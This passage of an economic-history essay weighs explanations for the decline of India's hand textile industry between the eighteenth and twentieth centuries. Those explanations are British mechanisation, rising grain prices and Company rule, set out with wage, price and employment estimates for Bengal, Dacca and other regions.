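Some direct evidence on labour costs comes from a table that the Manchester spinner John Kennedy supplied to a parliamentary committee on Indian affairs, reprinted in Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*. In 1812 the labour in a pound of 40s yarn cost 12 pence in England and 40 pence in India, and the labour in a pound of 100s yarn cost 34 pence and 143 pence. English spinning labour therefore cost roughly a quarter to a third as much as Indian, despite higher English wages. Schulze-Gaevernitz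 also reports that the English cost of spinning 40s had fallen to about 7 pence a pound by 1830. Kennedy's Indian figures were presumably second-hand, but an error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

### Why dear cotton delayed the change

British spinners may have been ahead by the 1790s, but Indian weavers did not feel the full effect until the 1830s, largely because Britain had to import its raw cotton. British mill owners wanted more cotton than growers could supply, and its price in Britain rose from about 10d a pound in the 1740s to 24d in the 1790s. In Bengal it was about 5d. As American supplies grew, the British price fell to 8d by the 1830s.

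Broadberry and Gupta combine the cost ratios for labour and cotton by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives each equal weight. The figures below are for Britain, with India at 100.

| | Wages | Raw cotton | Wages and cotton combined | Price of cloth before shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 1680 | 400 | 182 | 270 | 200 |
| c. 1770 | 600 | 320 | 438 | 200 |
| c. 1790 | 663 | 480 | 564 | 150 |
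| c. 1820 | 517 | 127 | 256 | 43 |

In 1790 British producers paid more than five times as much as Indian ones for labour and cotton, but sold their cloth at only one and a half times the price. Dividing the cost ratio by the price ratio puts their overall efficiency at 3.8 times the Indian level in 1790 and 6 times by 1820.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the effect of expensive cotton. If the raw cotton ratio had stayed at its 1770 level of 320, the combined figure for 1790 would have been about 460 instead of 564, and British cloth would have cost about 22 per cent more than Indian cloth instead of 50 per cent more. Expensive cotton therefore explains a good part of the delay, but British cloth would still have cost more than Indian cloth without it. Expensive weavers also contributed, though the abstract of the 2009 article mentions only raw cotton.

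### Home, then West Africa, then India

Shipping costs explain the order in which Indian producers lost their markets. Suppose Indian cloth costs 100 at an Indian port and shipping between India and Britain adds 20. A British producer whose cloth costs 110 can undersell Indian cloth in Britain, where it costs 120, but nowhere else. At 95, the British producer can also do so in West Africa, since shipping there costs both producers about the same. To sell in India, the British producer has to get the cost below 80.

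Broadberry and Gupta find these three stages. Until the 1770s Indian cloth was cheaper than British cloth even in Britain, and Lancashire mostly made fustians, which mixed cotton with linen.

Between about 1770 and 1830 British cotton cloth displaced Indian cloth in Britain and then in markets outside both countries. In 1784–86 Britain imported Indian cotton cloth worth £1,344,000 a year and re-exported £395,000 of it, leaving £949,000 for British customers. The amount left for British customers fell to £539,000 a year by 1794–96 and £46,000 by 1804–06. British duties on Indian cloth were high by the end of this period, so these figures alone can't show that Indian cloth lost on price. But as early as 1793 a committee of the Company's directors reported that shops were selling British muslins for at least a quarter less than Indian ones.

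West Africa is a better test because British home duties did not apply there. In the mid-eighteenth century British cottons did well there mainly when war interrupted the supply from India, and Indian cloth won back some of its market after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. Broadberry and Gupta cite the historian Joseph Inikori's finding that Indian and British cottons shared the West African market about equally in the second half of the century. Lancashire pulled decisively ahead only after the Napoleonic Wars, when raw cotton became cheap in Britain, as their argument predicts. The Company's treatment of weavers may also have made Indian cloth scarcer in West Africa, but it had been mistreating them since the 1760s, and Indian cloth continued to compete there for decades afterwards.

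In 1818 the East India Company closed its trading station at Dacca, a centre of Bengal's fine cloth trade. The historian Debendra Bijoy Mitra, whom Broadberry and Gupta quote, attributes the decision to "the sharp reduction in prices of English cotton goods" rather than to freight or duties.

British cloth had to travel to India, so Indian producers kept their home market longest. Britain's share of Indian cotton consumption rose from 3.9 per cent in 1831–35 to 35.3 per cent in 1856–60 and 58.4 per cent in 1880–81. Twomey similarly estimates a share of 10 per cent in 1850, a peak of 60 per cent in 1880–84 and a fall to 50 per cent by 1910–14.

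The first set of shares comes from Thomas Ellison, who wrote in 1886 and assumed that Indians always used 2½ pounds of cotton a head each year. Roy, however, finds that consumption per head rose between 1795 and 1940. If Indians used only 2 pounds a head in the early 1830s, Britain's share at that time would have been only slightly higher, at 4.9 per cent instead of 3.9, but Indian production would have fallen much less. On Ellison's assumption, the cloth made by Indian producers fell from about 360 million pounds a year in the early 1830s to 250 million in 1880–81, or by nearly a third. With 2 pounds a head at the start, it would have fallen from about 285 million to 250 million, or by an eighth. Much of Britain's gain would then have come from Indians buying more cloth. Twomey thinks that hand production for the home market began to fall only after 1850.

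### Testing the calculation

The British share of the Indian market was tiny in the early 1830s, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for 1820. If British cloth cost 43 when Indian cloth cost 100, British merchants would have sold far more of it unless carrying it to Indian buyers more than doubled its price. Inland transport was slow and expensive, but there is also reason to doubt that the British cost advantage was so large.

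The calculation's weak point is that it uses prices to measure productivity. Cloth can become cheaper because workers produce more, but also because raw cotton is cheaper or manufacturers accept lower profits. The calculation would count all of these as higher output per worker. It also can't serve as independent evidence that productivity made British cloth cheap, because it infers productivity from the fall in price.

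Broadberry and Gupta do check prices against labour hours. The price of 100s yarn and the hours needed to spin 80s yarn both fell by a factor of 15. This is reassuring for very fine yarn, where labour was most of the cost. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which uses the accounts of fourteen firms, finds that output per worker rose fastest among mule spinners between 1790 and 1815. There is therefore little doubt about the gains in spinning, but 1,625 is a figure for the whole industry, including weaving, which most British weavers in 1820 still did by hand.

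Counting the workers needed to supply and run one loom gives a different answer. An Indian loom needed 6.5 workers, made up of four spinners (the upper figure from the Bihar survey) and two and a half weavers. By Nagar's average, each spinner made about 37 pounds of yarn a year. A British spinning worker made 894 pounds in 1817, according to Kennedy's calculation, cited by Maw and colleagues. Spinning the same amount of yarn for a British loom therefore took about a sixth of one worker's time, and one weaver brought the total to about 1.2 workers. By this estimate, a British worker produced 5.6 times as much as an Indian worker and earned 5.2 times as much, so British unit labour cost was about 93% of the Indian level. If British weavers also used fly shuttles, and made seven yards for every four on an older Indian loom, it was about 59%.

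This is crude, and it probably understates the British lead because mill yarn was finer on average. But using the price of calico instead of the average export price gives a similar result. The price of calico fell by a factor of 3.5 from the early 1780s, which would put British output per worker at about 870 and unit labour cost at about 60, though this series misses any gains made in the 1770s. Britain's lead in labour costs for ordinary cloth around 1820 was probably considerably smaller than the figure of 32 implies. The lead was much greater for fine muslins, which needed far more spinning for each loom.

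A smaller lead fits the trade figures better. It would explain why Dacca's fine cloth was struggling by 1818, while most Indian weavers, who made coarser cloth, did not struggle for another decade or more. The real price of calico fell by a further 40 per cent between the early 1820s and the early 1830s, as power looms spread, and British cloth started to make headway in India only then.

Broadberry and Gupta's basic conclusion would hold even if their estimates contained large errors. To offset the wage gap, British output per worker only had to roughly double, from 250 in 1770 to 517 by 1820. They estimate that it grew more than sixfold.

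Their assumption that Indian productivity stood still is easier to accept. Indian output per worker would have had to triple to erase the British lead they calculate, and there is no sign of an increase near that size. In the early nineteenth century a loom cost about 2½ rupees, less than a weaver earned in a month, and weavers did not widely adopt the fly shuttle until after 1900. Productivity may instead have fallen if the Company's methods drove good weavers out of the trade. In that case the British lead would have been larger than they calculate, but coercion would have caused some of it.

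The Company's buying power also affects the Indian wages in the calculation. Broadberry and Gupta accept that it could probably hold down prices in some regions and periods. Suppose it kept weavers' pay a quarter below what competing buyers would have paid. With competition, the Indian wage in 1770 would have been 2s instead of 1s 6d, British wages would have been 450 per cent of Indian wages, and British unit labour cost would have been 180 instead of 240. The same correction lowers the 1820 figure from 32 to 24. Underpayment therefore makes Indian producers look more competitive than they would have been in a free market, and correcting for it strengthens the case for technology. The Company's pressure on weavers may also have helped Indian cloth to hold its foreign markets for longer, at the weavers' expense.

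### After 1860, with the same machines on both sides

From the 1850s Indian investors could buy the same kinds of machinery as Lancashire mills. Nagar (2026), in *Why Was India Able to Beat Britain At Jute But Not Cotton*, applies Broadberry and Gupta's method to cotton and jute factories in India and Britain between 1860 and 1940. Jute is a coarse plant fibre. The British jute industry was based in Dundee and the Indian one in Calcutta.

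British cotton workers earned about 4.5 times as much as Indian ones, while the cost of capital was only slightly lower in Britain. With similar machines, Indian factories should have been able to produce both cotton and jute goods more cheaply. Calcutta's jute mills did outcompete Dundee's, but Bombay's cotton mills could not dominate even the Indian market for most kinds of cotton goods until they got tariff protection.

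Nagar traces most of the cotton gap to the number of workers per machine, which was much higher in India. The extra workers did not systematically raise output per spindle when yarn and machinery were comparable. Historians have long disagreed over whether to blame bad managers, a sensible use of cheap labour or a slower pace of work. Nagar favours the last explanation, because firms that cut their workforces could have made such large profits for so long that bad management is hard to believe. This assumes that mill owners were able to cut the number of workers per machine, but workers may have resisted such cuts.

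Britain's machines are a good explanation for its advantage over India in 1820, when India had none, but Nagar's results complicate that explanation for later years. Having machines can't explain why Lancashire was still ahead in 1900, although producing more cloth per worker with the same equipment is also a form of technical superiority.

Coarse yarn for handloom weavers was the main exception to Bombay's difficulties. Indian mills won that market without a protective tariff, so some of India's remaining hand spinners lost work to machines in Indian factories.

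## The case that conditions inside India weakened its producers first

Indian weavers could undersell Lancashire for so long because cheap grain let them live on low money wages. Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that this advantage was shrinking well before British factories mattered much, for reasons inside India. In their account, the break-up of the Mughal empire and more frequent drought cut farm output. Grain prices rose, money wages rose with them, and Indian cloth lost its cost advantage. They made this argument in a 2005 working paper and published a revised version as *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (2008).

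They think factory production did most of the damage between about 1810 and 1860, when India lost much of its home market. Their claim about conditions inside India applies to the half-century before that, when the country lost its export markets.

### War, rent and rain

Around 1700 the Mughal emperors ruled almost the whole subcontinent. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, provinces such as Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad became effectively independent. The Mughals had taken at most 40 per cent of the harvest in tax. The new rulers often sold the right to collect taxes to private contractors, and the tax share rose to 50 per cent or more. In parts of north Awadh some cultivators kept only a sixth of what they grew. A peasant who keeps so little has less reason to tend the crop or invest in the land.

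Armies also took men and bullocks away from farming. When the Afghan ruler Ahmad Shah Durrani invaded in 1759, the cost of hiring bullocks between Benares and Patna rose by 500 per cent, although the nearest fighting was almost 600 kilometres from that route. War sometimes harmed textile production directly. Williamson (2008) notes in the conference paper *Globalization and the Great Divergence* that Maratha raiders from western India targeted looms in Bengal in the 1740s, and that war disrupted the cash advances many weavers relied on.

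The chance of drought in any year was 34 per cent between 1525 and 1649, 18 per cent between 1650 and 1774, and 40 per cent between 1785 and 1825. The drought of 1788–93 was worse than any in the previous century. It emptied many villages in the Godavari delta, a centre of export weaving.

### The model

Clingingsmith and Williamson's model has three sectors. One grows grain, which India does not trade abroad. Another grows export crops such as opium, indigo and raw cotton, and the third makes textiles. Labour is the only input, and workers can move freely between sectors.

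The argument rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that world markets set the prices of cloth and export crops, so Indian producers must accept them. The second is that workers live so close to subsistence that money wages must rise in step with the price of grain. The own wage in textiles then moves with the price of grain divided by the price of cloth, and by the formula given earlier, textile employment falls as the own wage rises.

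Suppose that 750 of 1,000 workers grow grain, 100 grow export crops and 150 make textiles, and that γ is a half in both export crops and textiles, so that a 1 per cent rise in the own wage cuts employment by 2 per cent. The price of grain rises by 5 per cent, so wages rise by 5 per cent. With the price of cloth unchanged, the own wage in textiles also rises by 5 per cent, and employment there falls by 10 per cent, to 135. If the price of export crops rises by 10 per cent at the same time, the own wage in that sector falls by 5 per cent and employment grows to 110. With the number of grain workers held fixed, textiles' share of employment falls from 15 per cent to 13.6 per cent, without any fall in the price of cloth or any new technology.

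The model has no equation for the demand for grain, so it can't show that bad harvests or high rents made grain expensive. That part of the argument depends on the historical evidence about war, taxes and drought.

### What happened to prices

By 1805–10 a piece of cloth bought less than a fifth as much grain as it had in 1765–70. The own wage in textiles, which is the wage relative to the price of cloth, more than doubled between 1765 and 1810, and Clingingsmith and Williamson find no sign that Indian textile workers were producing more. Grain prices rose almost four times faster in India than in England. England's own wage fell relative to India's, from an index of 100 in 1775 to 56 in 1815 and 26 in 1845.

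They point out that more than half of this fall, measured in index points, was complete by 1805, before large amounts of British mill cloth reached India. In proportional terms, however, the relative own wage fell faster after 1815, when British machines were clearly at work. It fell by 44 per cent in the forty years to 1815 and by another 54 per cent in the next thirty.

A bigger problem is that the own wage can rise because labour becomes more expensive or because cloth becomes cheaper, and only the first supports the theory. In Williamson's revised series, the own wage more than triples between 1765 and 1810, while the price of cloth falls by about half after 1785. If cloth cost roughly the same in 1785 as in 1765, that fall alone doubled the own wage, independently of grain prices, and wages needed to rise by only a little over 50 per cent to account for the rest. The Indian wages that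 Broadberry and Gupta use rose even less, by about a third between 1770 and 1820. Cloth was getting cheaper just as British spinners were adopting larger mules, so much of this supposedly pre-factory squeeze was probably an early effect of British machinery.

The rise in wages was also too small to remove India's advantage. By the earlier calculation for 1770, even if Indian wages had risen by a third, the labour in British cloth would still have cost 1.8 times as much as the labour in Indian cloth.

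### How good the data are

Clingingsmith and Williamson have no wage observations between 1750 and 1807 and draw a straight line between the two dates, so their series can't show when in that period wages rose. Most of the wages come from northern India. The grain index averages whatever prices survive for each year, from towns as far apart as Delhi, Pune and Madras. The cloth prices are London prices for muslin and calico until 1820 and American prices after that. A weaver in the Godavari delta may never have faced any of these wages or prices.

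Williamson accepts that the wage data are poorer than the grain data, and reports that using grain prices in place of wages gives the same pattern. But that substitution assumes that wages followed grain prices, which is disputed.

The 2005 figures suggest that wages did not follow grain prices closely. If cloth lost more than four-fifths of its value in grain, wages that kept up with grain would have pushed the own wage (the wage relative to the price of cloth) up more than fivefold. The own wage only "more than doubled", which implies that wages lost something like half their value in grain. The model requires that value to stay constant.

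### Did farming decline?

Historians once described the eighteenth century as a dark age between two strong empires. More recent work by Muzaffar Alam, Christopher Bayly and Peter Marshall emphasises that much of the Mughal administration survived in the successor states and that some of their towns prospered. Clingingsmith and Williamson reply that most Indians worked on the land, and that a town could grow rich on taxes that used to go to Delhi while the countryside around it got poorer. Much of their evidence of rural decline comes from Bayly's book.

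They also cite estimates that wages measured in grain were 30 to 44 per cent lower in 1789 than in 1600. This is evidence that workers became poorer, but it is also a problem for the theory, because if workers could survive on less grain, employers did not have to raise money wages whenever grain became more expensive.

De Zwart and Lucassen (2020), in *Poverty or prosperity in northern India?*, use new wage data and find that the gap with England widened after the 1720s and especially after the 1800s. The earlier widening gives some support to an early decline. Nagar doubts that the fall of the Mughals harmed farming much, because the Mughals had contributed little to it, particularly in Bengal.

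The timing also fits this case poorly. Mughal power collapsed in the first half of the century, so the effects of the collapse should be visible by 1760. In 2005 Clingingsmith and Williamson had no cloth prices from before 1765 and guessed that earlier data would show the same trends, but Williamson's longer series did not. Grain nearly doubled in price between 1700 and 1760, but money wages fell until 1740. Textile wages relative to the price of cloth fell until 1730 and then stayed flat, so Indian cloth became, if anything, more competitive. Williamson says so and dates the start of the decline to about 1760 instead of 1750.

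The estimated date of the climate shift also changed. The 2005 paper put it at 1735, probably because it used a fifty-year average, which for 1735 includes years up to about 1760. The annual record has two fifteen-year stretches without drought between 1720 and 1765. So grain prices doubled, perhaps because of war, while the rains were unusually reliable, and wages did not rise with them.

The evidence supports the theory better after 1760, when droughts became frequent, grain prices soared, and wages rose at least somewhat. Drought is the more convincing of the two domestic causes because its dates fit.

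### The comparison with other countries

Williamson's other argument rests on the terms of trade rather than Indian wages. British factory goods became cheaper everywhere, so countries that sold crops and bought cloth should have seen their terms of trade improve. Between 1800 and 1870 they improved by more than 200 per cent in the Middle East, South-East Asia and Latin America, but by only 15 per cent in India. Yet India's textile industry declined about as much as any. In 1800 India was a net exporter of cloth, and by 1877 imports supplied 58 to 65 per cent of its market. Williamson concludes that conditions inside India must explain the difference.

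But the terms of trade are a poor guide to what weavers faced. In 1811 cotton cloth still made up a third of India's exports, so when cloth became cheaper, the prices of India's exports and imports both fell. Weavers lost out even if the ratio between them changed little.

Mexico's terms of trade also improved only modestly, but imports rose only from 25 to 40 per cent of its cloth market. Williamson notes that the newly independent Latin American countries put very high tariffs on manufactures, which India under British rule could not do. Colonial trade policy could therefore explain at least part of what Williamson attributes to harvests and wages.

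### How many workers left

Taken literally, the model predicts a collapse in textile employment that the evidence doesn't support. If output per worker doesn't change, a doubling of the own wage cuts employment by at least half, whatever the value of γ, and by three-quarters if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0.75, the value Nagar uses for hand weaving, the fall is 94 per cent. But in 1800 Indians still made practically all the cloth that India used. Textile employment could have halved since 1765 only if Indians were buying roughly half as much cloth as before, and nobody has shown that they were. Nagar estimates that the yarn used on Bengal's handlooms rose from 23–25 million pounds a year in 1711–50 to just under 30 million in the decades after Plassey.

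Williamson answers the related objection that exports were growing by arguing that Company servants propped up demand between 1772 and 1812, when they bought Indian cloth to send their fortunes home. The net transfer to Britain peaked at about £1 million a year in 1784–92. Britain was importing about £1.3 million of Indian cotton cloth a year in the mid-1780s, so these purchases may well explain why exports held up. But Clingingsmith and Williamson put the transfer at around 2 per cent of Indian industrial output, far too little to hide the loss of half an industry. The transfer had also ended by 1816–20, while Bengal's use of yarn grew from 1815 until the 1860s.

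Williamson also estimates that exports were only 4 to 12 per cent of the Indian textile market in 1800, so growth in exports would not have made much difference. By the same reasoning, losing them would not have made much difference either.

The model overstates the losses because it treats all Indian cloth as if it sold at the world price. Transport costs protected inland weavers from foreign competition. A village weaver who paid more for grain could charge more for cloth, though customers who also paid more for grain might buy less cloth.

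Export weavers did come under pressure, but even for them prices can't show how many left the trade, because a weaver whose costs rise may carry on and earn less. At Khirpai some of the underpaid weavers fled, but many went on weaving. Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell before 1800, but this doesn't prove that Indian output fell, since a share also falls when other countries grow faster.

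### Whether the causes were domestic

Clingingsmith and Williamson call a cause domestic if it affected what India could produce, and foreign if it worked through world prices. A tax the Company imposed on Bengal's farmers therefore counts as domestic. They think domestic causes mattered most from about 1760 to 1810, a period that began just as the Company was taking control of Bengal. They see no reason to think the tax burden fell under the British, and say it rose at first. If heavy taxation cut Bengal's harvests after 1765, the Company was responsible, and a nationalist historian could use the same evidence to blame British rule.

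Their witnesses include John Holwell, who wrote in the 1760s that the fall of the Mughals had caused "a scarcity of grains in all parts" and higher wages. Holwell had a stake in the question, having briefly been the Company's governor in Bengal.

The droughts, Durrani's invasion and the Maratha raids, which are also on the list, had nothing to do with the Company. The Company did not set the rents in north Awadh either, since Britain annexed Awadh only in 1856.

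It is also unclear how much the Company's taxes reduced harvests. Nagar points out that the British land tax was a fixed sum of cash, not a share of the crop, and that in Bengal the government fixed it permanently in 1793, so a landholder who grew more paid no more tax. On this view the tax made people poorer without discouraging them from farming, and so would not have made grain expensive. The argument is weaker for the years before 1793, when officials could still raise the tax and might have done so after a good harvest.

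De Zwart and Lucassen think any blame the colonial state bears for India's poverty is for failing to improve a situation that had already deteriorated by the time Britain dominated the subcontinent in about 1820. That is reasonable for northern India, where their wage data come from, but harder to apply to Bengal, where the Company had been collecting the taxes for 55 years by 1820.

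## How many textile jobs India lost, and where

If the Company's methods or expensive grain ruined India's textile workers, large job losses should show up before about 1820, whereas if machine-made goods did, most of the losses should come later. A count of jobs would help to decide between these explanations, but India had no general census until the early 1870s. Estimates for earlier years have to rely on indirect evidence, such as cotton crops, loom taxes or sales of cloth.

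### World shares and a survey of Bihar

The most quoted figure measures India's share of world manufacturing output, not jobs. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, which Hai cites, that share fell from 24.8 per cent in 1750 to 1.4 per cent in 1913. Even if Indian output had stayed the same, its share would have fallen that far if world output had grown about eighteenfold. Nagar, adjusting Roy's estimates, finds that India's cotton cloth output rose from 1,066 million square yards in 1820 to 1,695 million in 1900, including mill output. A good part of the fall in India's share must therefore reflect faster growth elsewhere.

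Amiya Kumar Bagchi made the first systematic attempt to count jobs, in a 1976 article on Gangetic Bihar. He compared the survey that Francis Buchanan made for the Company in 1809–13 with the 1901 census, and concluded that the region had lost much of its industrial employment. Roy objects that such employment figures mix full-time and part-time workers, so a woman who spun in the afternoons might count as a spinner in one source and not appear in the other. Nagar, drawing on earlier critics, adds that Buchanan probably overestimated the population, from which he calculated the number of spinners. Buchanan's figures also imply more spinners per loom, and more cotton, than the region probably had. These errors would all make the starting number too high and the decline too steep.

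Loom counts are a somewhat better guide. Buchanan put the number of looms in South Bihar at 42,888 around 1810, and an official committee found 21,598 in the same districts in 1942. The decline could have happened at any time in those 130 years. Nagar accepts that weaving in Bihar declined, probably more than in other regions, so Bihar is a poor basis for estimating losses in the rest of India.

### Working backwards from cotton

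Michael Twomey's *Employment in nineteenth century Indian textiles* (1983) estimates how cloth purchases varied with prices and incomes after 1880, when the statistics are better, and uses that relationship to estimate how much cloth Indians bought earlier in the century. It then calculates the number of jobs by assuming an amount of labour per yard. The method treats handloom and mill cloth as the same product, which Nagar thinks makes early output too large. Twomey's employment estimates are still close to Nagar's, because Twomey also assumes more output per worker than Nagar does.

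Roy starts with the cotton crop. In 1880 India had about 8 million acres under cotton, yielding about 90 pounds of cleaned cotton an acre, or 720 million pounds. India exported 442 million pounds, leaving 278 million. Roy assumes that a tenth of this went into quilts and other uses, and that spinning wasted a quarter of the rest, which leaves 188 million pounds of yarn. India exported 34 million pounds more yarn than it imported. The remaining 154 million pounds, at 5.2 square yards to the pound, made about 800 million square yards of cloth. Subtracting the mills' output gives the amount made by hand.

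Nagar divides these amounts by yearly output per worker, about 37 pounds of yarn for a hand spinner and, before 1900, about 403 square yards of cloth for a handloom weaver. In 1860 Indians spun 168 million pounds by hand and wove 1,035 million square yards, which implies 4.54 million spinners and 2.57 million weavers. Nagar's August 2026 article uses the same approach. The figures below come from the 2024 thesis and are in millions of full-time workers.

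| | Hand spinners | Handloom weavers | Mill workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 0 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| 1900 | 0 to 0.81 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
| 1920 | 0 to 0.81 | 2.43 | 0.31 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 0.53 |

The hand-spinning figures for 1900 and 1920 are zero because Roy's data contain no hand-spun yarn for those years. Nagar thinks the true number was probably close to the 1940 figure of 0.81 million. If so, India lost about 3.7 million spinning jobs between 1860 and 1900. Handloom weaving lost 0.89 million jobs between 1860 and 1880, recovered by 1900, and then lost 0.74 million by 1940.

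The number of workers in cotton spinning, weaving and mills fell from 7.1 million in 1860 to 3.4 million in 1940, which is strong deindustrialization. In weaving alone, deindustrialization was only weak until 1900. India had slightly more weavers in 1900 than in 1820, but its population had grown from about 205 million to 294 million.

For comparison, Nagar cites estimates that about 250,000 British handloom weavers lost their occupation to the power loom, and that Britain had half a million hand spinners before mechanisation. The two groups together made up at least 3 per cent of the British population. India's losses between 1860 and 1900 were a little under 2 per cent of its population, even counting the weaving jobs that were later recovered. Nagar also estimates that machines eliminated about 6.5 million hand-spinning jobs in China, although China kept its own government.

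### How far to trust the numbers

Nagar deliberately assumed low output per worker to avoid understating the losses. More realistic figures would cut the estimated number of weavers before 1900 by about a quarter, but other assumptions matter more.

The official returns for 1860 show only 3.44 million acres under cotton. Roy raised this to 5.04 million because the returns imply that cotton growing in central and southern India expanded implausibly fast afterwards. The correction is sensible, but without it Roy's method gives about 71 million pounds of yarn in 1860 instead of 168 million, and Nagar's would then give 1.9 million spinners instead of 4.54 million.

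Roy's conversion of yarn into cloth is also shaky. Roy assumes 6.5 square yards of cloth per pound of yarn for 1820 and 1840, a ratio taken from a bundle of Indian clothes that a Major Briggs showed to a parliamentary committee, but 5.2 for 1860. Handloom output looks flat between 1840 and 1860 only because the ratio changes, and using 5.2 for both years shows growth of a quarter.

Whether weaving appears to have recovered by 1900 depends on the year chosen. Plague in Bombay had cut yarn production in 1900, so Nagar used figures for 1901–02 instead. Roy's 2011 paper puts handloom output in 1900 at only 646 million square yards, which would have employed 1.6 million weavers, not 2.84 million. The higher number is easier to believe, since Hai cites an estimate that a third of India's 13 million industrial workers, or over 4 million people, wove cotton by hand in 1901, though many may have woven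 only part-time.

The gap in the evidence that matters most for the argument about causes is before 1820. Roy estimates that India spun 170 to 221 million pounds of yarn in 1795 and 161 million in 1820. If the upper figure is right, spinning lost the equivalent of 1.6 million full-time jobs before much British yarn had reached India. Roy gives good reasons for preferring the lower figure, chiefly that war was disrupting cotton growing and trade in the 1790s. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2004), in *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule*, accept that job losses before 1810 are hard to detect, because exports were a small part of the industry. The estimates put most of the losses after 1860 but can't rule out an earlier decline in spinning.

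### The American Civil War and the hand spinners

Until the 1860s, hand spinners had some protection from the machines that made their work uncompetitive elsewhere. Much Indian cotton, especially from the north, had short fibres that machines handled badly, so mills abroad bought it only as a last resort. Between 1795 and 1859, 74 per cent of the cotton exported from Bengal went to China, which had no mechanised spinning mills.

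When the American Civil War cut off American cotton in 1861, foreign firms adapted their machinery to Indian cotton and kept buying it after the war. India's net exports of raw cotton rose from 204 million pounds in 1860 to 442 million in 1880. Hand spinners had to compete with mills around the world for raw cotton, and the weavers who relied on hand-spun yarn suffered too.

Hand spinners lost work between 1860 and 1880 mainly because British cloth and costlier cotton reduced weaving on the handlooms they supplied. Nagar attributes the collapse of hand spinning to the growth of Indian mills, which is doubtful for the years before 1880. Indian mills made 81 million pounds of yarn in 1880, but India exported 67 million pounds that year. By Roy's figures, Indian handlooms got 84 per cent of their yarn from hand spinners in 1860 and 82 per cent in 1880. Mill yarn replaced hand-spun yarn on the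 handlooms mostly after 1880, when weaving recovered and hand spinning didn't.

These are national averages, and some places changed sooner. Peter Harnetty's *'Deindustrialization' Revisited* (1991), a study of weavers in the Central Provinces, cites a report from Nimar in the late 1860s, where English yarn cost a quarter as much as local yarn and had replaced it for all but the finest cloth. In Chanda, a more remote district, English yarn was just arriving, and weavers used it only for second-class goods.

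### Why patterned cloth survived

Mill yarn was better than hand-spun yarn of the same fineness, so it replaced hand-spun yarn almost completely wherever it was cheap.

Cloth was more varied. Men commonly wore the dhoti, a plain white wrap that power looms could make easily. Women wore saris, which usually had colours, borders or patterns. Nagar suggests that cheaper dhotis could even help handloom weavers by leaving a family more money for a sari or wedding clothes.

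The figures for the period after 1880 fit this. Handlooms supplied on average 27 per cent of the cloth Indians used between 1880 and 1940, and this share moved little even when relative prices changed a lot. Roy finds that purchases of handloom cloth hardly responded to price in the nineteenth century, while a 1 per cent rise in the price of imported cloth cut purchases of it by about 1.5 per cent. Neither finding rests on a proper series of handloom prices. Roy estimated handloom prices from those of cotton and yarn, leaving out weavers' pay, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The official committee of 1942 looked at much of the same evidence but thought that price competition was decisive.

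Patterned cloth didn't protect every weaver. Handloom output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, while cloth imports rose by more than half. The weavers who lost work presumably made plain cloth.

After 1900 weavers adopted the fly shuttle, and output per weaver more than doubled by 1940. Their loyal customers did not buy enough extra cloth to keep everyone at work, and total handloom output rose by only 70 per cent. Foreign cloth can't explain this second decline in jobs, since tariffs on it were rising. In one town in central India, after the government handed out fly shuttles and the price of cloth fell, the weavers' caste resolved to burn them and go back to throwing the shuttle by hand.

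### Dacca and Bengal

Dacca is the usual example of India's ruined textile industry. According to a 1776 report, Dacca had 8,400 looms weaving for export, including to other parts of India. This work employed 25,200 weavers and 80,000 spinners but used only about 660,000 pounds of cotton a year because the yarn was so fine. By 1846 Dacca had about 4,410 looms weaving fine yarn, and more than nine-tenths of the yarn was imported.

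At three weavers to a loom, Dacca lost about 12,000 weavers in seventy years. (Nagar's text gives 13,230, but that seems to be the number who remained.) More than 70,000 spinners lost their work. The losses were terrible for Dacca but came to less than 2 per cent of India's hand spinners and less than half a per cent of its weavers.

The finest muslins outlived the export trade. They still used local hand-spun thread, and James Taylor, a British official in Dacca, judged the pieces made for the Great Exhibition of 1851 "fully equal" to those of the Mughal court. Power looms couldn't make them, so Nagar blames their later decline on changing Indian tastes, pointing out that princes, landlords and merchants could still afford them. But British rule had impoverished many of the courts that used to buy them, so politics may have mattered more than Nagar allows.

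For Bengal as a whole, Nagar estimates how much yarn handlooms used by adding raw cotton supplies and yarn imports and subtracting exports. In normal years, yarn use fell from about 29 million pounds at its eighteenth-century peak to no less than 25 million by the 1830s. This implies that at most 62,500 weavers and 100,000 spinners lost their jobs. Bagchi estimates, and Hai repeats, that at least a million textile workers in Bengal lost their jobs between 1809 and 1828.

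In a 2009 article, Indrajit Ray estimates that Bengal and its neighbouring provinces had lost about half a million jobs by the late 1840s. Nagar objects that Ray assumes every yard of imported cloth replaced a yard of local cloth, when Indians may have bought more cloth overall. Nagar also thinks imported yarn was equivalent to about 90,500 maunds of raw cotton, rather than the 18,000 Ray counts. With that correction, Ray's upper estimate of cotton use in the 1840s is 563,000 maunds, almost the same as the 565,000 of the 1790s.

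There are strong objections to treating Ray's figure as a count of jobs that disappeared. But the calculation is still useful as a measure of how many more people could have worked in textiles if Bengal had kept its exports and its home market. When the population grows and the industry doesn't, each person has less chance of making a living from weaving, even if no weaver is dismissed.

The large fall in Bengal came after 1861, when the cotton its weavers had relied on began going to foreign mills, and it was mostly over by 1890. The size of the fall is uncertain. In some years Nagar's method gave a negative amount of cotton for Bengal's weavers, so Nagar had to average neighbouring years.

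### Madras, Punjab and the Central Provinces

Madras fared better. The government there taxed looms until 1862 and counted them just before it abolished the tax. Nagar finds no fall in the number of looms over the nineteenth century, although there were fewer relative to population. He finds strong growth after 1900. In 1901, according to Hai, Madras had 13 handloom weavers for every 1,000 people and Bengal had about 4. By 1942 Madras had more than twice as many looms as Bengal, although it had fewer people.

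Prasannan Parthasarathi disagrees about the early period, arguing in a 2009 essay that weaving in South India declined sharply between 1790 and 1820 and again in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Parthasarathi also argued that weavers responded to imports by working their looms part-time. The evidence for the first decline includes a loss of 3,000 looms in Rajahmundry, an important export centre, and a low count in Vizagapatam.

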